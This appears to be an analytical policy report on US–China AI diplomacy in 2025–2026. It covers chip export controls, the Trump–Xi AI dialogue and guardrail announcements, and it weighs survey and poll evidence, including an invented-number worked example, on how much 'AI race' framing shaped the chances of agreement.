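Members of both parties attacked Xi during the week of his visit, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, told the Senate that he would have advised Trump not to invite Xi for "such a lavish welcome". Mitch McConnell and three other Republican senators pressed for arms for Taiwan. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted Trump to confront Xi over China's support for Iran, with which the United States was at war. The House select committee on China released a video calling Xi "the biggest opponent of freedom and liberty in the world".

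None of them asked Trump to refuse the AI dialogue. Wicker said he hoped for some progress when the two leaders discussed trade and AI, then ended by calling Xi an oppressive dictator. He did not explain what he meant by progress, and one remark in a floor speech commits him to very little. But he opposed inviting Xi and still wanted him to agree to something on AI, a combination that doesn't show up in counts of hostile bills.

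The day before the leaders met, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. Their request, given in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, called for standards for developing and testing AI, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They cited safety incidents that they said had shown that untested models could threaten infrastructure.

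This letter is the clearest call from Congress for the highest level of agreement. Seventeen of the 47 members of the Senate Democratic caucus signed it, and no Republicans did. It was also easy to sign, since a minority party can ask for a treaty without negotiating it or defending its terms.

Democrats remained hawkish on China while calling for AI guardrails. Chuck Schumer and three other Democratic senators held a press conference that week to oppose looser chip controls. Schumer said that the country "can and must" both set guardrails on AI and keep its lead by restricting China's access to American technology. After the summit, at least 19 Democratic senators signed a statement criticising it as short on substance and calling for arms for Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance*.

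Congress put its serious legislative effort into chips. Cotton's bill would make companies build location tracking into advanced chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar one 42–0 in March. Another bill, from the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts with Schumer among its sponsors, would push allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to hostile countries or face American controls on their own firms' exports. Republicans agreed to put both in the annual defence bill, which then stalled until after the elections. Either measure would worsen relations with Beijing if it passed, but American officials could still meet Chinese officials to talk about AI.

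### Chip rules and guardrails in November

The Congress elected on 3 November does not take office until January 2027, so it had no power over anything Trump agreed that month, though the campaign may have influenced him. Voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. Trump responded by telling communities to charge for data centres and keep building them, which suggests that voters had not changed his mind about AI generally.

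A week after the vote, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would go further than the September announcement, which mentioned only an exchange of views. It would not restrict either side's models, but officials who might one day have to verify a limit would get some practice working together.

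Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly faulted Lutnick's Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

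Commerce released the new rule on 16 November. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but many had been renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure for chips. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. Commerce also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally withdrew Biden's diffusion rule. It scheduled the change to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump was to meet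 Xi.

Commerce described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm also explains that Commerce had previously told companies its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House passed the bill, but the administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The president can therefore tighten controls without Congress as easily as he can open talks.

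Bessent had attacked Sanders in April for meeting with Chinese scientists. By now, Bessent's department was leading the dialogue with Beijing, and it had also written the rule that cut off Chinese companies.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he raised this after trade, drugs, migration and fraud, and before Taiwan. The next day, in Washington, Trump went much further, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". Bessent told an interviewer that the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

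Eight weeks earlier, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So his public position had changed. Beijing's account of the meeting mentions neither joint guardrails nor military AI.

### How much they agreed

| Result | Level of agreement | Who has announced it | What has no published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Official talks | Both governments | An agenda, or a record of the first session |
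| Channel for incidents, September 2026 | Incident channel | Both governments | A definition of an incident, and what each side must report |
| People involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Statement of principle | Bessent | Agreed wording, and any Chinese confirmation |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Unclear | Trump | Everything, including a date for negotiations |
| Limits that each side could check | Verified limits | Nobody | Everything |

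The military principle is harder to judge than the table suggests because Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major operation should begin without a person. Under the second version, an AI system could choose targets in a small battle. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

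The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House published a sentence it could hold Beijing to. The newer Shenzhen principle covers a broader subject, but it is a weaker form of understanding until Beijing confirms it in writing.

Trump and Xi had another chance to publish a text at the G20 summit in Miami, set for 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But the administration had asked to keep the G20 out of governing AI, so an announcement by the two leaders was more likely than one by the whole group.

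### Why the talks began when they did

Trump's wish for good relations with Xi explains much about the summits. By December 2025 he had paused part of the blacklist and allowed sales of the H200 chip, and he later delayed arms for Taiwan. That wish explains less about the AI dialogue. He had wanted a trade deal for months before anyone in his administration showed interest in AI risk, and as late as September he was resisting new guardrails.

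Trade bargaining explains how the talks were organised better than why they happened. Because the AI dialogue sat under the trade mechanism, Bessent and He, who were already meeting, could add a session without creating a new institution. But there is no sign that either side cut tariffs in exchange for the dialogue, and a trade truce was in force from November 2025 without producing AI talks. The arrangement is risky because a breakdown in trade could end the AI dialogue too, and the truce runs only to January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the truce.

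Of the possible explanations, alarm about AI fits the timing best. The White House took up an emergency channel within weeks of the release of Mythos, and officials gave the model as the reason. Those officials were speaking just before a summit, when they had reason to make a new initiative sound urgent. But their account is consistent with the fact that the administration had previously ignored the subject for more than a year.

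The two leaders agreed to the talks in May, before the summer's incidents and the July letter from employees of AI companies, so those events didn't start the talks. They may have hastened the first session and made Bessent more eager for an alert system. But the American idea of a channel was already circulating in May, so the attack on Hugging Face isn't needed to explain even the details. By November Trump was also dealing with a series of technology failures that led him to replace the White House's cyber director. NPR connects the failures to his announcement of guardrails but doesn't report that AI caused them.

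Beijing's interest in AI talks hardly changed. That explains why it accepted so quickly once Washington asked, but not why talks began in 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese seemed in the earlier talks to treat AI much as they had treated climate, as a pillar of cooperation that steadied the wider relationship, while the Americans sent national security officials to discuss specific risks. Treating AI this way also makes the dialogue easy to suspend as a punishment, as Beijing did with climate talks after Nancy Pelosi went to Taiwan.

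The most likely explanation is that good relations made talks possible and alarm over Mythos put AI on the agenda. Good relations alone produced nothing on AI in the six months after Busan. Nobody can say whether the alarm would have been enough during a trade war, because Mythos appeared during a truce.

### What the two years did to the four explanations

The agreements on talks and an incident channel are evidence against the claim that hostility prevented agreements. The governments agreed to both in the same week in September 2026, when Congress was as critical of Beijing as in most earlier years. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that hostility had eased in the White House, where it mattered. But they would then be giving up much of the original claim, which held that Washington as a whole left a president little room. It is also hard to blame hostility to China for the lack of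 verified limits in this period, since Kratsios and others rejected outside control of AI on principle.

The belief that the United States is in an AI race with China also did little to prevent negotiations, since Bessent and Trump both held it and negotiated anyway. Bessent defended the military understanding in the same interview in which he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump announced joint guardrails while insisting that companies build their data centres in the United States.

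Some evidence supports the companies' critics, though. The administration's early lack of interest in AI talks matched what the industry had been asking for at home. Huang flew to Beijing with the president in the same month that Washington granted licences for H200 sales. In September, groups representing most of the large AI companies lobbied against the chip bills, warning that the legislation would hand AI supremacy to competitors. Anthropic was an exception. But Nvidia's influence failed in November, when the Treasury wrote rules restricting where the company's chips could go.

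The November rule is the most interesting event of the two years for the argument about governance researchers. Trump's Treasury and security staff extended control of computing power from chips that China buys to chips that it rents, even though the Biden officials who had designed the 2022 ban were out of office and Trump had dropped their successor policy. The researchers' policy no longer depended on them. Their critics can take this as proof of how deeply the idea had taken hold, and their defenders as proof that Washington would have adopted it anyway.

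Trump met Xi three days after Washington tightened the chip controls, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI. This weakens Paul Triolo's argument that the controls made agreement on safety impossible. But the controls do make verified limits harder to agree on, because a government that has just cut off another's access to computing power will struggle to persuade it to declare how much it has.

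These events most support the explanation that stresses presidents' choices. In 2026 Trump reopened talks, agreed to a channel and claimed a principle on military AI without asking Congress for anything, and Congress did not try to stop him. He had advantages a Democrat would have lacked, including a party in control of both houses and a reputation for toughness on China. He also kept to agreements that cost no American company anything. If the guardrails he announced are ever to restrict what those companies may build, he will probably need Congress to pass a law.

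## How much independent weight the researchers' framing carried

Some AI researchers advised Washington to stay ahead of China, chiefly by keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Others advised it to cooperate with Beijing so that neither country would cut corners on safety. The government acted on the advice about chips in October 2022. It did not hold formal AI talks with Beijing until May 2024, and it has never agreed to a limit on AI that either side could check.

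This contrast can roughly separate the researchers' influence from the mood of the officials they advised. If similar people gave both kinds of advice and officials acted quickly on only one, the officials' own views probably decided which. But the two groups of advisers differed in more than their advice, which weakens the comparison.

### Advice to cooperate, 2017 to 2025

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned about talk of an AI race in November 2017, a month before the Trump administration declared engagement a failure, so the advice to cooperate did not come too late. They also asked what researchers could do about the danger, and looked for ways to encourage collaboration by describing the rush to build powerful AI differently. Their paper shared the best paper prize at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, so their colleagues noticed it.

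Some of those colleagues doubted that changing the language would achieve much. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, accepts in discussing Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh that a race makes safety precautions and dialogue less likely, whether the race is real or only a story. But it concludes that in practice "an AI race has long since established itself".

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reached more powerful readers with *Beyond The AI Arms Race* because *Foreign Affairs* published it in November 2018. They reported that the phrase "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They also quoted Dean Garfield, president of a technology trade group, who had called fears of a Chinese edge in AI "grounded in hysteria". His remark is some evidence against the account in which technology companies built the race story,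 since one of their chief lobbyists was playing it down in 2018.

Professional policy advisers made the same case. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (April 2019) argued that the arms race narrative was a mistaken view of the risks from AI and created new ones. Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (December 2019) argued that a practical mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than a race. Both pieces appealed to the national interest, so officials could not easily dismiss them as naive.

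It is hard to find a policy that changed because of the researchers' framing. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, when the chip controls had already been in force for a year. Hass and Balin offer an explanation in *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. Under Trump, they write, great power competition had become the organising principle of American foreign policy, and people compared the rivalry with the Cold War almost daily. Talk of an AI arms race suited that policy, and official statements from both governments reinforced it.

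Scientists had more success working with one another. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of co-authors for Americans. Western and Chinese scientists also write joint statements about the gravest risks at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. This cooperation in research has grown, but China Focus says the two governments were not cooperating on rules and enforcement in early 2026.

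The dialogues may have helped officials by showing them which dangers scientists in both countries recognised. But the Geneva talks and the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons did not depend on the scientists, since the talks came out of a promise between Biden and Xi and the sentence matched existing American policy.

Bucknall and colleagues tried to meet the hawks' objection directly. Some methods of making AI safer also make it more capable, and testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon can expose secrets. They therefore looked for subjects on which rivals could cooperate without giving much away, and chose verification methods and shared protocols. The 22 authors included people at RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, so the proposal had a route into government. In November 2026, Scott Bessent hoped to exchange methods for testing models, which was fairly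 close to what they proposed. He may have got the idea from researchers, or from officials looking for a modest next step.

Members of the AI safety community also criticised one another. In 2023 a safety researcher wrote to the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, because its newsletter had listed what "China" was doing to get chips, including smuggling them and developing its own. The researcher objected that several companies and officials had done these things, and that calling them all "China" made them sound like a single opponent. Another member replied that the US government cared a great deal whether Google or Alibaba got more chips, so the rivalry was real enough.

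A year later, in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) criticised the laboratories and their investors for moving in two years from promising benefits for all humanity to describing a contest with one winner. She thought this won them support in government but gave China a reason to race too. Such criticism may have restrained some researchers, but most officials probably never read it.

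### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In 2026 people inside the AI laboratories took the argument to Washington. In July "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies, asked for help building tools to slow AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he wanted AI companies to have outside evaluators and to coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

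Trump was dismissive at first. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report, published two days after the essay, in which he said the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI.

The letter and the essay came after Trump and Xi had agreed to hold AI talks, but could have influenced what followed. Eleven days after Amodei's essay, 17 Democratic senators asked for an agreement with technological verification, and in November Trump announced "joint guardrails" that he had been reluctant to consider in September. But the senators justified their request with safety incidents, and by November Trump was also dealing with a series of technology failures. The calls to pace AI may have made such an agreement easier to ask for, though it is impossible to say by how much.

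Anyone who proposes slowing AI development has to answer the objection that a government that restrains its own companies may hand the lead to a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a detailed reply, Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only at sites the inspectors had checked.

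The paper's main condition is that a mutual pause answers the objection only if each government can discover cheating early enough to respond. A government that found the other advancing in secret would restart its own programme if recovering its position was worth the extra cost and danger. The timing of the pause also matters, because a country that is behind could catch up just when AI is most powerful.

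By 2026, some of the people arguing for cooperation had accepted part of the argument for racing. In 2017 Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to stop describing AI as a race. Plan A starts from the worry that one side will get ahead and tries to design an agreement that would hold despite that worry. Amodei had spent the previous two years calling for tight chip controls and an American lead, so he had given Washington arguments for both racing and cooperation.

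Rendall and colleagues conceded less. In October 2026 they argued that at most one country can win an AI race and it may not be the United States, that fear of falling behind could push a government toward war, and that humanity could lose control of AI whoever was ahead. They wanted Washington to pursue cooperation on safety and also to improve safety at home, which would not depend on China's consent.

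### Did officials take the advice that suited them?

The simplest reading of this history is that officials listened to researchers who told them what they already believed. A president who sees China as a rival has more use for someone who can say which Chinese purchases matter most than for someone who says the rivalry is the problem. On this reading, the race framing supplied details and justifications for a policy that hostile officials would have wanted anyway.

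The best evidence comes from cases where one person recommended both chip controls and efforts to work with China, as Saif Khan did in his Senate testimony of March 2021. The controls came 19 months later and the Geneva talks 38 months later. His standing and connections were the same for both requests, so they can't explain the difference.

Publication does not explain it either. *Foreign Affairs*, the magazine that foreign policy officials are most likely to read, printed both the article by Zwetsloot and colleagues in 2018 and Ben Buchanan's article on computing power in 2020.

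Trump's officials were as selective as Biden's. They allowed sales of the H200 chip to China even though Amodei, one of the most prominent people in AI, objected to selling Beijing advanced chips. The president then brushed aside Amodei's call to slow down. In November 2026 the Commerce Department did tighten the chip rules, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The inference has limits, though, because advocates of beating China were also better placed to influence policy, regardless of what officials wanted to hear. Buchanan, Khan and Tarun Chhabra worked on the chip controls inside the White House, while most of those who argued mainly for cooperation stayed in universities and think tanks. Biden's team may have hired the three for their views, as Jacobs would suspect, but they could also have won their posts through expertise and then persuaded colleagues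 who had no firm opinion. Buchanan recalls that few officials cared about AI in 2021, which fits the second possibility better.

They could also point to something the government could do on its own. The Commerce Department already knew how to write export controls and could put them into force without asking Congress or Beijing. Advocates of cooperation had no such option, because an agreement needs a partner, technical staff who can speak for each government, and a way to check compliance. Even a president who found both arguments equally convincing would probably have acted on chips first. The 38 months that Khan's second request took may therefore reflect the difficulty of arranging talks as much as officials' reluctance.

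Framing can also change officials' views. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is reshaping how policymakers, industries and the public in both countries understand the relationship. If she is right, officials who first adopted the race story because it fitted their views may have become more hostile to cooperation by using it. The dates don't rule this out, since hostility and race talk grew together after 2017.

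### What experiments have found

An experiment could test whether talk of an AI race changes minds by exposing only some people to it. The closest attempt is by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Their funders included Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. They surveyed 2,000 Americans, randomly divided into four groups. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, one group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official. Another read that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a plea from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people, and the fourth read no article.

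Everyone then gave an opinion on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation included common safety standards, so an opinion on the second statement is close to an opinion on an AI agreement.

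The messages had little effect on people's views. The article about staying ahead of China did not noticeably reduce support for cooperation. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, cutting agreement with military investment by 27 percent. People also did not treat cooperation and military investment as opposites. The correlation between their answers on the two was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other.

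This is weaker evidence against the power of race talk than it looks. Before the experiment, all four groups, including the one given no article, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The experiment therefore compared different messages about a race, with no group unexposed to the idea. The participants were also ordinary Americans, surveyed when about half the country still had a favorable view of China. An official with a security clearance and a boss who wants to contain Beijing might respond differently.

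A conservative polling group, America's New Majority Project, found a bigger effect on a different question. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limited or allowed rapid AI development in the United States, then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for fast development rose from 19 to 33 percent, and support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent. No comparison group answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the pollsters wanted. The group's summary gives no date or sample size. The question was also about domestic rules, although 74 percent said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI.

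Other polls suggest that the race argument reduces support for regulation without reversing it. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) and TIME report similar results. A coalition of artists worried about AI paid for the poll that Jones reports, and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, ran the one in TIME, so both groups had an interest in the results. None of these polls included a question on whether Washington should make a deal with Beijing.

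Two further experiments touch on agreements or rivalry but were too small to settle much.

- In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online community interested in AI safety estimated the chance of US–China agreements over the next century. About half first imagined being president while China handed its armed forces to a rapidly improving AI. Their estimate for a mutual pause was 19 percent, against 13 percent for the others, and for mutual inspections 28 percent against 23. These are forecasts, which say nothing about whether people wanted the agreements. In two other small experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, similar exercises did not significantly change support for cooperation, which was already high.
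- Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, told 199 Americans about a new technology and varied who owned it, without mentioning a race. On average people wanted the government to encourage domestic technology more than foreign technology. For an advanced technology the average score was 3.5 if it was American and 2.6 if a competing country owned it. Suspicion of a rival can therefore lower support without any story about winning, though the question was about using a product.

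In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. People more familiar with AI products such as ChatGPT cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND concluded that the worry came from broader rivalry with China rather than from fears about AI. This is only weak support for the view that hostility came first, because someone can use ChatGPT every day without hearing an argument about AGI.

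Using the same survey, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that Americans who wanted their country to lead also accepted shared oversight. When asked whom they would trust most to run very capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above", but more than half of those who named an institution chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

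The link with leadership is less encouraging than it sounds. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose every option, including no oversight at all, over "none of the above", and the increase was smallest for multinational partnerships. Such partnerships also need not include China.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, in which people compared hypothetical policies with randomly varied features. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries that would have to sign an agreement. Talk of an AI race might explain this, but so might the two countries' large AI industries.

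Beliefs about the race have spread. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, only 7 percent of Americans called Chinese AI research the best in the world, and 10 percent said that of American research. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was, though many were unsure. The two surveys asked different questions, and DeepSeek's success could have changed people's minds without any influence from lobbyists or researchers.

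None of this research tests whether hearing race framing changes people's support for an AI agreement with China, and none of it tests members of Congress or White House staff, whose opinions matter most. No experiment of either kind appears to exist.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Without such evidence, any figure for the researchers' influence has to come from judgement. This table uses invented probabilities to show how that judgement would work and which part of it matters most. Each probability is the chance of an AI agreement in an imagined Washington with neither cause, one of them, or both.

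| Invented case | Neither | Race framing alone | Hostility alone | Both | Framing's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Second set | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 39% |
| Official talks only | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Verified limits only | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 44% |

In the first set, race framing lowers the chance of an agreement by 0.15 if Washington is not hostile to China, from 0.50 to 0.35, and by only 0.05 if it is, from 0.10 to 0.05. Someone who thinks framing came first would use the larger figure, and someone who thinks hostility came first would use the smaller one. Averaging them gives 0.10. Game theorists call this way of dividing an effect between causes the Shapley value. The two causes together lower the chance by 0.45, so framing accounts for 22 percent of the drop and hostility for 78 percent.

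The second set changes only the two middle values. Framing now lowers the chance by 0.10 without hostility and by 0.25 with it. The average, 0.175, is 39 percent of the same total drop of 0.45. Both sets start at 0.50 and end at 0.05, so a reader could not decide between them by observing Washington as it actually was.

Framing's share depends mostly on one of the middle values, the figure for hostility alone. With the other values unchanged, raising that figure from 0.10 to 0.30 doubles framing's share from 22 to 44 percent, while raising the figure for framing alone from 0.35 to 0.40 lowers the share to 17 percent. The question behind the dispute is therefore how likely an agreement would have been if Washington had been hostile to China but had not thought of AI as a race.

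That figure also shows what would have happened if researchers had avoided race talk in the Washington they actually faced, which is what critics care about most. Their restraint would have raised the chance of an agreement from 5 to 10 percent in the first set and from 5 to 30 percent in the second. The larger increase would give the critics a serious charge to make.

The average can also mislead when the fall is overdetermined. If either cause alone would have cut the chance to 0.05, the calculation gives each cause half of the fall, although removing just one of them would have changed nothing.

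It also assumes that the causes are separate. If people in AI safety became more hawkish after spending time in Washington, as some of them say, part of the effect attributed to their framing was due to Washington's hostility to China. If Xiao is right that race language deepens mistrust, the framing also added to that hostility and is responsible for part of its effect.

Framing's share may differ from one level of agreement to another, as the last two rows of the table suggest. Race framing is mainly an argument against slowing down, and an official who believes it can still pick up the phone, as Bessent did. Framing might therefore do little to prevent talks and rather more to prevent limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* similarly claims that the arms race narrative reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. But for verified limits, framing's 44 percent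 is a share of a very small number. Such limits had only a 10 percent chance to begin with, because they would be hard to check even between friendly countries, and framing lowers that chance by an average of 4 percentage points.

Nobody has observed a hostile Washington without talk of an AI race. The closest comparison is with other subjects the two governments dealt with in the same years. Biden's officials restored military contacts, got Chinese help against fentanyl and renewed the science agreement while Congress was passing laws against Beijing, and none of those subjects was framed as a race to AGI. That suggests that hostility alone left a reasonable chance of talks on AI. But the comparison overstates that chance, because the governments had cooperated on science for decades and had no similar record on AI.

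The nearest comparison for verified limits on AI is the US–China nuclear arms control talks, which Beijing broke off in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Those talks collapsed without any argument about AI, and they had not come close to producing limits. Their lack of progress suggests that verified limits on AI were unlikely given hostility alone, which leaves less for the researchers' framing to have prevented.
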